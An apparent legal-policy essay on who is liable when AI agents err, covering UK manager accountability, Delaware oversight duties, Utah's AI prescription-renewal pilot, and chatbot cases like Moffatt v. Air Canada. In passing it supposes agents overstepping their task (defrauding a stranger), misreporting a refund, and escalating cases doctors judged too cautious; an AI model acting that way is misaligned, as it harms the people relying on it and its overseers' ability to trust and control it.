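Suppose a bank's AI agent decides thousands of loan applications a day, and the supplier updates the underlying model. The agent starts rejecting applicants it would have accepted the week before. The senior manager for lending is responsible for these decisions but may not have known about the update. Reasonable steps might include a contract that requires the supplier to announce updates, a set of test applications to run after each one, and an automatic halt if the approval rate moves too far. A manager who had arranged these measures could show evidence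 of control without reviewing individual applications.

Mills recommended that the FCA clarify what the duty requires in such cases. The review also calls for firms to keep testing AI systems after deployment and to have controls that detect when a system exceeds its expected bounds. No participating firm asked for a different model of accountability, but responses suggested that clearer guidance would make managers more confident about adopting more autonomous AI systems.

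The FCA may not define "reasonable steps" precisely any time soon. *The Mills Review*, a commentary by the law firm CMS, notes that the review leaves the term's meaning open and that upcoming reforms to the regime are not expected to settle it. In *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026), Slaughter and May expected a guide to good and poor practice later in the year, but no separate AI rulebook.

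### Directors in Delaware

Company directors are much harder to hold liable for weak oversight. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where the Court of Chancery hears disputes about how directors run them. In *Caremark* (1996), the court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company's significant legal and compliance risks. The Delaware Supreme Court confirmed in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors can breach this duty by failing to implement any reporting system, or by having one and consciously failing to monitor it, for instance by ignoring red flags.

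Shareholders usually bring a *Caremark* claim on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company, not to the people the company harmed. These claims seldom succeed. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes that Chancellor Allen, who decided *Caremark*, called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

Two lawsuits about Boeing illustrate when directors can be liable for weak oversight. In the first, shareholders alleged that the board had not properly monitored aircraft safety, after 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed hundreds of people. The court let the claim proceed, and it ended in 2021 with one of the largest settlements ever in a suit of this kind. According to Wachtell Lipton (2026), after the crashes Boeing created a board safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, set up a safety organization that reported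 to the committee, and added a presentation on safety risks to every board meeting.

In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing jet in midair. Shareholders sued again, alleging that the directors had ignored signs of systemic manufacturing problems and set unsafe production targets. This time the court dismissed the case, holding on August 13, 2026, that even gross negligence is not enough for a *Caremark* claim. Directors must have acted in bad faith, which means they knew they were not doing their duty.

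Boeing's shareholders treated almost every report of a manufacturing risk as a red flag. The court rejected this because it would have turned the company's thorough reporting into evidence of disloyalty. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026), shareholders must allege that a red flag clearly signaled illegality or impending damage to the company, that the directors consciously ignored it, and that it was closely related to the harm that followed. A general warning about factory quality does not meet that test.

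Some claims do survive a motion to dismiss. In a 2026 decision covered in Akin's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026), the court refused to dismiss claims that certain directors and officers of eXp World Holdings had failed to respond in good faith to red flags of sexual misconduct. An $8 billion claim against Meta's directors and officers reached trial in July 2025, and the parties settled on the second day. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog calls it perhaps the first *Caremark* trial involving a director of a public company.

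None of these cases was about the oversight of AI. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, May 2026) reports that no Delaware court had yet decided a *Caremark* claim on that subject. The existing decisions give some indication of how a court might rule. Suppose the retailer from the refund example discovers that its AI agent has sent thousands of refunds to the wrong people, in breach of consumer law. Shareholders might have a claim if the directors had read repeated reports of misdirected refunds and knowingly done nothing. They would probably lose if the directors had received only a general warning that AI agents make mistakes, or had approved a repair that proved inadequate.

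### How the thresholds affect behavior

Suppose a monitoring system for a company's AI agents costs $1 million a year and would reduce the yearly chance of a $100 million loss from 5% to 2%. It would prevent an average of $3 million in losses a year, so it is worth buying. A brokerage firm that refused to buy it would have trouble showing that its supervision was reasonably designed. A UK senior manager who turned it down would need a good explanation of why that was reasonable. But directors in Delaware who discussed the system and honestly decided against it would probably not be liable under *Caremark*, even if the decision was grossly negligent.

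The standard for brokerage firms gives them a reason to spend on supervision, because a sound system is also a legal defense. However, a firm must follow its procedures, not just have them, to use that defense. A firm whose employees ignore a demanding manual may be worse off than one whose employees follow a modest one, which gives firms a reason to promise less. Firms may also come to see penalties as a cost of doing business. Knight had a strong reason to prevent another malfunction because it bore the $460 million loss itself, but a firm whose AI agent mainly harms other people might face only the fine.

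A manager's personal liability is harder to treat as a business cost. Mills argued that it could restrain firms that were racing to adopt AI and would otherwise regard sanctions as "a priced risk". Personal liability could also make managers too cautious. A manager who risks a career-ending penalty but receives little of the profit may reject an AI agent that would serve customers better than the existing staff. Or the manager may require human approval for every action, which creates a reassuring record even if the approvers barely look at the actions.

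*Caremark* gives directors a strong reason to set up some kind of reporting system and respond to serious warnings, but much less reason to improve a mediocre system, since good faith already protects them. However, if courts applied a stricter rule and treated every internal warning as evidence against the board, directors would have a reason to ask for fewer reports on how often their AI agents fail.

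## Medicine: supervised clinicians and AI that renews prescriptions

A patient who wants compensation for harm from bad care has to sue for malpractice, because neither a FINRA penalty nor a *Caremark* lawsuit would provide any. It may be hard to tell whom to sue, because an operation can involve a surgeon in private practice, nurses on the hospital's payroll and an anesthesiologist from a separate company. Courts and legislatures have spent decades working out when the doctor in charge is liable for someone else's mistake. Utah is now testing how much supervision an AI system needs when it renews prescriptions.

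### The captain of the ship

In *McConnell v. Williams* (1949), an intern at a Pennsylvania hospital carelessly applied silver nitrate to a newborn's eyes and damaged them. The intern worked for the hospital, but the family sued the obstetrician who had delivered the baby. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled that a jury could find the obstetrician liable for the intern's negligence. It compared a surgeon in an operating room to the captain of a ship, who is in charge of everyone on board.

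The "captain of the ship" doctrine is a form of vicarious liability that does not require an employment relationship. It helped patients when charitable hospitals in many states were immune from negligence claims. Once courts abolished that immunity, patients could sue the hospital that employed the careless nurse or intern, so they needed the doctrine less. Surgeons also had less and less real control over the specialists around them.

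The Texas Supreme Court rejected the doctrine in *Sparger v. Worley Hospital* (1977), a case about a sponge left inside a patient. It held that the ordinary rules apply, so a surgeon's liability for a nurse's mistake depends on whether the surgeon had the right to control how the nurse did that particular task. Some states keep a narrower version of the doctrine, and a hospital may also owe its patients a nondelegable duty.

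Naming a doctor as the person in charge of an AI system therefore may not settle who is liable for its mistakes. A surgeon can order a second sponge count before closing the wound, but a doctor has no similar chance to step in when software renews a prescription in their name at 3 a.m. A court that follows *Sparger* would probably give weight to that difference.

### Physician assistants

A physician assistant (PA) is a licensed clinician who examines and diagnoses patients and prescribes drugs, in most states under some arrangement with a doctor. State laws have traditionally limited the PA's scope of practice, required a doctor to be available, and required the doctor to review some of the PA's charts.

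In California, a written practice agreement sets out what a physician assistant (PA) may do. The doctor can be elsewhere but must be reachable by phone or online while the PA examines a patient. Until 2020, doctors who supervised PAs through written protocols had to review and sign at least 5% of the resulting charts within 30 days. California then left chart review to the practice agreement. Utah relaxes its requirements as a PA gains experience.

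Suppose a physician assistant (PA) sends home a man with chest pain, and he has a heart attack that night. He can sue the PA, and the PA's employer will normally be vicariously liable. To show that the supervising doctor was negligent, he needs evidence of poor supervision, such as the doctor letting the PA handle cases beyond the PA's training or ignoring a call for help. States differ on whether a supervising doctor who is not the employer can also be vicariously liable.

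Reviewing 5% of charts would probably not have saved this patient, because it leaves most decisions unchecked. That is easier to accept for a PA, who can lose their license and be sued personally, than for an AI system.

### What Doctronic's AI system may decide

Doctronic runs an AI health assistant and a network of doctors who see patients by video, so it is both a developer and a deployer. It joined a Utah program that temporarily suspends particular state rules so that companies can test AI products. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, the state's licensing division agreed not to take action against the company for letting software renew prescriptions, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement. Federal law is a separate obstacle,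 but the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if the drug is one of roughly 190 on an approved list. It cannot start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in the patient's health. It approves the renewal if clinical guidelines support it. It must pass complex or conflicting cases to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for one.

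Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received but not, for example, recent blood test results. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) concedes that this gap matters most for chronic disease, for which Doctronic renews prescriptions. A patient's kidney function may have worsened since the original prescription without the patient knowing. The memorandum still recommends that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their full medical records. It notes that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and that pharmacists can already issue emergency refills based only on a pharmacy's records.

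The memo did call for tighter rules on riskier drugs. Before renewing a blood thinner, for instance, the system should ask about unusual bruising and planned surgery, and it should send the case to a doctor if the patient answers yes to any screening question. The office also wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, off the list, and the state has since removed it.

### How the doctors' review shrinks

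The agreement reduces human review in three phases. In the first, a Utah doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, the system sends renewals directly to the pharmacy and doctors review every decision afterward. In the third, they review 5–10% of renewals each month and a quarterly analysis of the cases the system escalated. From the second phase on, the system is clearly an AI agent, because it acts before anyone approves.

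The first phase originally covered 250 patients and the second covered the next 1,000. Under stricter rules described in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions and get the office's approval before it can advance from the first phase. This prevents easy allergy renewals from qualifying the system to renew blood thinners.

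Accounts differ on what follows the first phase. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fortune (2026) that doctors would check a random 10% of renewals after the first 250 in each category, which would skip the agreement's second phase. A 10% sample has a 90% chance of missing any given bad renewal. Even reviewing every renewal afterward may be too late if the patient has already taken the pills.

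The phases reproduce the three traditional controls on PAs. The approved list limits the scope of practice, the escalation rules make a doctor available, and the sampling resembles chart review. But a PA has years of training and a license before chart review begins, while the independence of Doctronic's system depends on how it performs during the trial.

Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter that called for an immediate suspension of the agreement and complained that the board had learned of it only afterward. Officials refused in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it does not address the later ones.

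### What the trial has found

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as lab results, for the other 9%. They agreed with 69% of the escalations and considered the other 31% too cautious.

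A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had not approved. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, at least one of the two doctors found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. At these rates, the system would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests. The first doctor would decline to approve about 65 of them, including about 22 that the second doctor would not approve either.

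The 97% agreement rate probably overstates how well the system performs. Only cases in which the first doctor disagreed with the system got a second opinion, which could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The most useful comparison is with how often doctors agree with each other. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the system about as often as with each other. The state has started an independent evaluation.

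Agreement between doctors and software is only a proxy for safety. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between doctors and its software as minor-to-moderate risks at most. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, and the state did not yet have robust evidence that patients benefited.

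After seven months, the trial was still in its first phase, in which a doctor reviewed every renewal. The published results therefore show little about how the AI system performs alone. Utah has nonetheless expanded the program. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on three new trials in which AI could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

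### Malpractice insurance and the doctor's name

Doctronic carries a malpractice policy that covers its AI system, and Utah requires companies in its prescribing trials to have such insurance or self-insure. This makes it more likely that an injured patient can collect what a court awards. But a liability insurer normally pays only if the insured party is legally liable, so the policy does not determine whether Doctronic is liable for the system's mistakes.

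Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Utah's AI office asked Doctronic to delete the first provision and to stop applying the cap to renewals in the trial. The office reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising the clinical judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. Utah now says in its FAQ that companies in the program may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

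Every renewal also carries a licensed doctor's name. The FAQ presents this as a guarantee that a practitioner is accountable for each order. Under Doctronic's agreement, however, the licensing division will not discipline a doctor who relies on the system and serves only as the named prescriber. Patients keep their right to sue, but this doctor has less reason to supervise carefully than a PA's supervisor does.

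Suppose the system renews a woman's blood thinner without asking about her upcoming surgery, and she bleeds badly. In the first phase, she could bring an ordinary malpractice claim against the doctor who approved the renewal. In the third phase, there may be no such doctor, but she could argue that Doctronic designed the questions carelessly. The state's memo would help her because it called for that question. But if the questions were well designed and the system skipped one, she might be unable to show that any person was careless. She would then need the court to treat the system's mistake as Doctronic's.

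Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not resolved the company's responsibility, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

### Advice to English hospitals

NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against England's National Health Service (NHS), considers patients far more likely to sue the organization that treated them than to sue an AI system's developer or manufacturer. Its indemnity schemes cover care that involves AI, even if an employee used a tool that the hospital had not approved.

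It advises hospitals to protect themselves through contracts. A supplier should have enough indemnity cover, and the contract should give the hospital a clear way to recover money from the supplier after a claim. Hospitals should also record which version of each tool was in use and when. Without that record, a hospital may be unable to show what a doctor saw on screen two years earlier.

Clinicians are advised to "always" check an AI system's results before making a clinical decision. English courts generally ask whether a responsible body of doctors would accept what the clinician did, and whether that view withstands logical analysis. NHS Resolution notes that no case has yet clarified how this test applies to AI. It expects disputes over whether a clinician relied on AI appropriately, used it as trained, or disregarded its known limitations.

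The guidance works for a tool that analyzes an X-ray and leaves the decision to a radiologist. It would rule out the later phases of Utah's trial, in which the software makes the decision and a doctor sees it afterward or not at all. An English hospital that deployed such a system would have difficulty claiming it had followed the guidance.

### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), by Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer, tested how the public judges doctors who receive advice from AI. In the study, 2,000 US adults each read one of four versions of a story in which an AI system recommended a drug dose. The dose was either standard or unusual, and the doctor either accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version.

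Participants judged the doctor more leniently for accepting a standard recommendation than for rejecting it. But when the system recommended an unusual dose, they showed no similar leniency if the doctor rejected it and gave the standard dose. Following accepted practice and following the AI system both seemed to count in a doctor's favor.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Michael Bernstein and colleagues had 1,334 participants read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. In the brain bleed case, 56.3% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI, 50.0% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and 72.9% when the system had found it. In the cancer case, 65.2% sided with the patient when the radiologist had not used AI and 78.7% when the system had found the cancer.

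Support for the patient in the brain bleed case fell from 72.9% to 48.8% among participants who learned that half of the abnormalities the system flagged were false alarms, even though the system had been right about this scan. The effect was weaker in the cancer case.

These experiments suggest that supervising AI can be risky for a clinician. When a doctor wrongly overrules the system, there is a record that the software was right, but no such record exists when the doctor agrees with a wrong answer. The safest course for the doctor may therefore be to accept every warning, which leads to unnecessary tests and defeats the purpose of having a doctor check the software.

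Doctronic's reviewers could face this problem. They considered 31% of the system's escalations too cautious. If a reviewer renews a prescription that the system declined to renew, and the patient is harmed, the patient's lawyer will point to the escalation. The published 31% figure might help the defense, much as the false alarm rate did for the radiologist. A written record of the doctor's reason for the decision would also help. Catherman (2025) cites Peter Kolbert, a claims executive at an insurance organization, who urges clinicians to document everything they do.

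Real trials may turn out differently, because the participants read short descriptions alone, whereas jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together. In both experiments, the AI also gave advice to a doctor, so neither tested how people would judge a doctor who was supposed to supervise software that had already acted.

### Liability for a system the doctor cannot inspect

Doctors object that they may be liable for mistakes in systems they cannot examine. The developer knows how the model was trained and tested, and can change it overnight. The doctor sees only a recommendation, may not know why the system made it, and may work for an employer that requires using the system. In most US states, providers remain liable when they use an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that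 Anderson, speaking at Newsweek's AI Health Summit, also described a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI developers over responsibility for AI agents.

The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm. Its October 2026 framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). The framework also criticizes suppliers' indemnification clauses, which could undermine this principle by making a hospital cover its supplier's legal losses. Even if a court found that the supplier's faulty software had injured a patient, a hospital that had agreed to such a clause could still end up paying.

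The usual reply is that doctors have always relied on things they cannot inspect. They order blood tests every day, though few could explain how a laboratory analyzer works. Negligence law requires only that they rely on the machine reasonably, for example by repeating a test when the result does not fit the patient's symptoms. A doctor who does this and is still misled has a good defense. Patients also benefit from being able to sue the provider that treated them, which can then try to recover the money from the supplier.

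This reply is more convincing for hospitals than for individual doctors. A hospital can test a system on its own patients, demand notice of updates, refuse a one-sided indemnity clause and stop using a product that performs badly. A doctor who has three minutes to review each renewal can do none of this. The doctor can fairly be held responsible for missing a drug allergy plainly visible on the screen. But if the hospital sets a pace that makes careful review impossible, a patient would have a stronger case against the hospital for how it organized the work.

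## Air Canada's chatbot and the employer's liability for employees

A patient injured by a mistake in Doctronic's software may need a court to hold the company responsible even if nobody there was careless. Employers are already liable in this way for their employees' mistakes. Companies have begun to lose cases over false statements by their AI systems, and the results closely resemble employer liability. But the judges used different legal reasoning, which may not work when the software does more than provide information.

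### The bereavement fare

The best-known of these cases is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow applications after the trip.

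Moffatt bought a one-way ticket at full fare the same day, bought another on November 16 for the trip home, and applied for the reduction on November 17. An Air Canada representative eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wrote that this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The argument would have been weak even if Moffatt had spoken to a person, because companies are routinely held responsible for what their employees tell customers. Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the website and held Air Canada responsible for all the information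 there, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot, so he did not have to decide whether a chatbot resembles an employee.

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence that covers careless false statements. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline had made it carelessly, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Such claims are an exception to the usual rule against recovering purely economic losses. Rivers found a duty of care because Moffatt was the airline's customer. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

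The weakest part of the decision is the finding of carelessness. Rivers concluded that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he did not name any test or safeguard the airline should have used. Air Canada had not told him what kind of chatbot it was, so it is unclear whether the case involved generative AI. In effect, he inferred carelessness from the wrong answer. A company with good testing records could argue that one wrong answer is little proof of carelessness, and a court would find almost no guidance in *Moffatt* for assessing that argument.

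Lawyers disagree about how much the case matters. Sookman (2024) called it a milestone, though an incremental one, since earlier law had dealt with automated tools that followed a fixed program. Hedley (2024), in an email to a mailing list of legal scholars, considered it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and there was no oral hearing. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts.

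*Moffatt* would help the customer in the refund example with only part of her complaint. The retailer's AI agent told her that the money had reached her, and she relied on that statement when her rent came due. But the agent also paid her refund into a stranger's account, which is an action rather than information on a website.

### Two German rulings

German judges have explained in more detail why a company is responsible for what its software tells people. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled against a cosmetic clinic run by two men who call themselves "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". The clinic's chatbot had told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither was, and had given them two specialist titles that do not exist.

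The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued the clinic and has made the judgment available. According to it, the clinic argued that the chatbot acted autonomously, that nobody controlled its individual answers, and that an outside company had built it and trained it only on accurate material. The judges held that the chatbot was merely a technical means of communicating with patients, not a third party, so the false answers were the clinic's own conduct.

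The judges relied heavily on the clinic's control over the chatbot. After the association complained, the clinic had the chatbot instructed to answer questions about specialist titles neutrally and added a filter that blocked the German word for a specialist. The judges took these quick changes as proof that the clinic had had enough influence over the chatbot all along.

The judges added that the clinic would have lost even if it were liable only for failing to take precautions, because cosmetic patients would obviously ask about a doctor's qualifications and the clinic could have installed the same safeguards before launch. They named a specific precaution, which Rivers did not do in *Moffatt*. Their reasoning is less convincing for questions that nobody would expect. A deployer can easily write a filter once someone has pointed out the mistake, but cannot write one for every false answer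 an AI system might give.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the Hamm ruling as consistent with *Moffatt*. But the ruling was not final as of June, and the Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

Sixteen days after the Hamm ruling, a regional court in Munich decided a case about Google's AI Overviews, the AI-generated summaries that appear with search results. Two related publishing companies had found that searching for their name with the German word for "scam" produced a summary describing them as known for dubious practices. The summary had confused them with unrelated businesses, and none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

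Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, so it should be liable only if it failed to act after learning of an obvious violation. German courts apply that rule to ordinary search results. In its judgment, LG München I (2026) refused to extend it to the summaries, for several reasons:

- **Authorship.** The summaries had their own wording and structure, and made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages.
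- **Control.** Google had introduced the AI system, and only Google could influence its algorithms. It could also compare a summary with the pages behind it.
- **Necessity.** People need search engines to use the internet, which is why the courts had protected them. They can manage without AI summaries.
- **A gap in protection.** The publishers could not sue the owners of the linked pages, who had never made the false claims.

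Google also said that users know they should check AI-generated answers. The judges replied that a false statement is not harmless just because a reader could disprove it, and that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check them.

The judges issued an interim injunction barring Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google said it would appeal, according to ASIS International, an association for security professionals.

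Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, concludes that any company that places a generative AI system between itself and the public now "owns what that system says". That may be too broad. Both German cases were mainly about injunctions, which do not require proof of fault, whereas claims for damages generally do. Neither court awarded damages for a loss. Both cases also concerned published statements, where it is natural to ask who the author is. That question makes less sense when an AI agent deletes a customer's files.

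### Responsible as for an employee

*Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*, published in March 2026 by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, covers agents' actions as well as their statements. It tells businesses that they are responsible for what an AI agent does "in the same way" as for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers.

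One of the CMA's examples is an AI agent that processes refunds. The business should design it around customers' legal rights and the terms of their contracts, test it before launch, and have someone with appropriate experience regularly review its exchanges with customers. If the agent keeps ignoring an extended returns period, for instance, the business should quickly correct its instructions.

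The retailer in the refund example would have trouble with this guidance, because no employee looked at the exchange until the customer complained. But the CMA was explaining consumer law, under which the business itself owes duties to its customers, so the CMA doesn't have to show that an employee, or anything like one, committed a wrong. The comparison with employees shows a business how seriously to take its AI agents, but does not bring the agents under the law of vicarious liability. Someone who is not a customer, such as a person whose bank details the agent leaks, may have to rely on other law.

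### When an employer pays for an employee's wrong

In US law, the employer's liability for employees is called respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer". *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes section 7.07 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, which makes an employer vicariously liable for a tort that an employee commits within the scope of employment. An act is outside that scope if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer.

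English courts first ask whether the wrongdoer was the defendant's employee or in a relationship akin to employment. If so, they ask whether the wrong was so closely connected with the work the defendant had authorized that it can fairly count as part of that work. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an internal auditor who put the payroll data of almost 100,000 colleagues online. His job had given him access to the data, but he was pursuing a grudge against the company.

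Some courts focus less on what the employee wanted and more on the risks the business creates. *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (Huberman, 2021) discusses *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). A drunk member of the US Coast Guard turned wheels on the wall of a drydock for no apparent reason, and his ship fell against the dock and damaged it. He was not trying to serve the Coast Guard, but the court held the government liable. Sailors regularly crossed the dock drunk when returning to their ships, so the damage was a characteristic risk of the enterprise. If he had damaged property on a street on his way to the ship, the government would not have been liable.

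The Supreme Court of Canada took a similar approach in *Bazley v. Curry* (1999). It held a nonprofit organization liable for an employee who had sexually abused children in its residential care home, because the organization had materially increased the risk by putting him in that job. Such liability is meant to compensate victims and encourage safer work, and it also reflects the principle that a business that gains from an activity should bear the losses typical of it.

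All three reasons seem to apply to AI agents. Someone harmed by an AI agent has an even greater need to sue the organization, because they cannot sue the agent. The organization chooses the agent's tasks and limits, so liability could lead it to choose more carefully. And if a retailer saves money by automating refunds, some misdirected refunds are a typical cost of doing so.

An AI agent also has no private errands or grudges. When it does something strange, it is often pursuing its assigned goal by a bad method, so the Restatement's test might exclude fewer of its mistakes than one would expect, though agents that exceed their instructions raise other problems. A deployer would be worse off than an employer in one respect, because it could only try to recover the damages it paid from a supplier, while an employer can usually recover them from the employee, at least in theory.

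### The missing wrongdoer

The main obstacle is that vicarious liability requires a wrong by someone other than the defendant. If the driver in the furniture shop example had driven with proper care, the shop would owe the pedestrian nothing on this basis. An AI agent is not a person and owes no legal duties, so it cannot commit such a wrong.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes English law for new technologies, took this position in July 2026 in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*. This legal statement covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. It does not bind courts, but Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, notes that courts and practitioners have widely cited the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

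*You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) summarizes the statement as saying that an organization cannot be vicariously liable for the actions of an AI system, because the system has no legal personality. The organization can still be vicariously liable for a person who caused the harm by using AI negligently. Suppose an employee of the retailer mixes up two columns while connecting the AI agent to the customers' bank details, and refunds go to the wrong people. The retailer would be liable for the employee's mistake under the ordinary rules. If every employee had been careful and the agent simply chose the wrong account, there would be no wrong by an employee for which the retailer could be vicariously liable.

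The Taskforce does not regard this as a reason for a new liability regime. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Taskforce's central conclusion is that English law can generally deal with harm from AI by allocating responsibility to people and companies. A claimant can look for negligence in how they designed, tested or deployed the system. The final statement also contains more on nondelegable duties than the draft did, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026).

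US law has a similar obstacle. The official commentary on section 1.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, published in 2006, states that a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent. It treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, even when the programs malfunction in ways nobody anticipated. The commentary predates software that can plan a week of work, but a court that wanted to treat an AI agent as a legal agent would still have to explain why it was departing from the commentary.

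The effect is clearest when software replaces a person. Suppose a physician assistant renews a blood thinner without asking about upcoming surgery, and the patient bleeds badly. The employer is liable for the assistant's carelessness, however well it trained the assistant. If Doctronic's software omits the same question, the patient must prove that Doctronic itself was careless. Using software instead of a person therefore gives Doctronic a defense that the employer lacks.

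### The case for extending the doctrine

Several scholars have proposed closing this gap by extending vicarious liability, so that the organization would be liable whenever an AI system did something that would have been a tort if a person had done it. Ramakrishnan, who opposes the idea, cites Anat Lior's 2020 article on "AI respondeat superior" as an example.

Huberman has worked out how such a rule could work. Courts would treat autonomous machines as "pure legal agents", which could make their deployers liable but would have no rights or duties of their own. A claimant would have to show that the machine's outward behavior fell below the standard expected of a reasonable person, that the defendant deployed it in a relationship similar to employment, and that the harm came from a characteristic risk of that deployment. The damage to the drydock came, in much the same way, from a characteristic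 risk of running a ship.

Negligence law makes the first of these steps less odd than it sounds. Courts ask whether a driver drove as a careful person would, not whether the driver meant well or tried hard. They could judge software's behavior the same way without deciding whether it has a mind.

Huberman also answers critics like Gabison and Xian, who point out that an AI system cannot agree to become anyone's agent. Human agents have interests of their own, so the law requires their consent and then imposes a duty of loyalty on them. A machine that exists only to serve its deployer's purposes has no interests to protect or restrain, so both requirements would be redundant. That seems right for liability to outsiders, since it makes no difference to a person hit by a delivery van whether the driver was loyal to the shop.

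Many legal rules depend on what a wrongdoer intended, and AI systems may have no intentions in the human sense. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that the law should use objective standards of conduct instead, so that organizations cannot reduce their responsibilities by replacing people with software.

Treating an AI agent like a contractor would protect the business that uses it and leave an injured person with no one else to sue. The law already lets businesses limit their liability by hiring contractors, as the furniture shop did when it booked a self-employed courier, but the injured pedestrian could still sue the courier, who might have insurance.

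Extending the doctrine would still be a large step for a judge. Huberman describes the proposal as controversial and accepts that lawmakers could set up compensation schemes instead. But those schemes would require legislation, and injured people will bring claims in the meantime.

### Ramakrishnan's objections

The most thorough critique comes from Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale. He writes mainly about the companies that develop large AI models, so some of his arguments apply less well to deployers.

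He begins with gaps in what vicarious liability covers. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to buy party supplies, and while browsing the web the agent starts an unrelated conversation with a stranger and defrauds them. A court would have to stretch the scope of employment a long way to include the fraud. Vicarious liability also doesn't cover a developer that has released a model for anyone to download, because the model no longer acts for the developer. This second gap hardly affects deployers, whose AI agents are working for them when the harm occurs.

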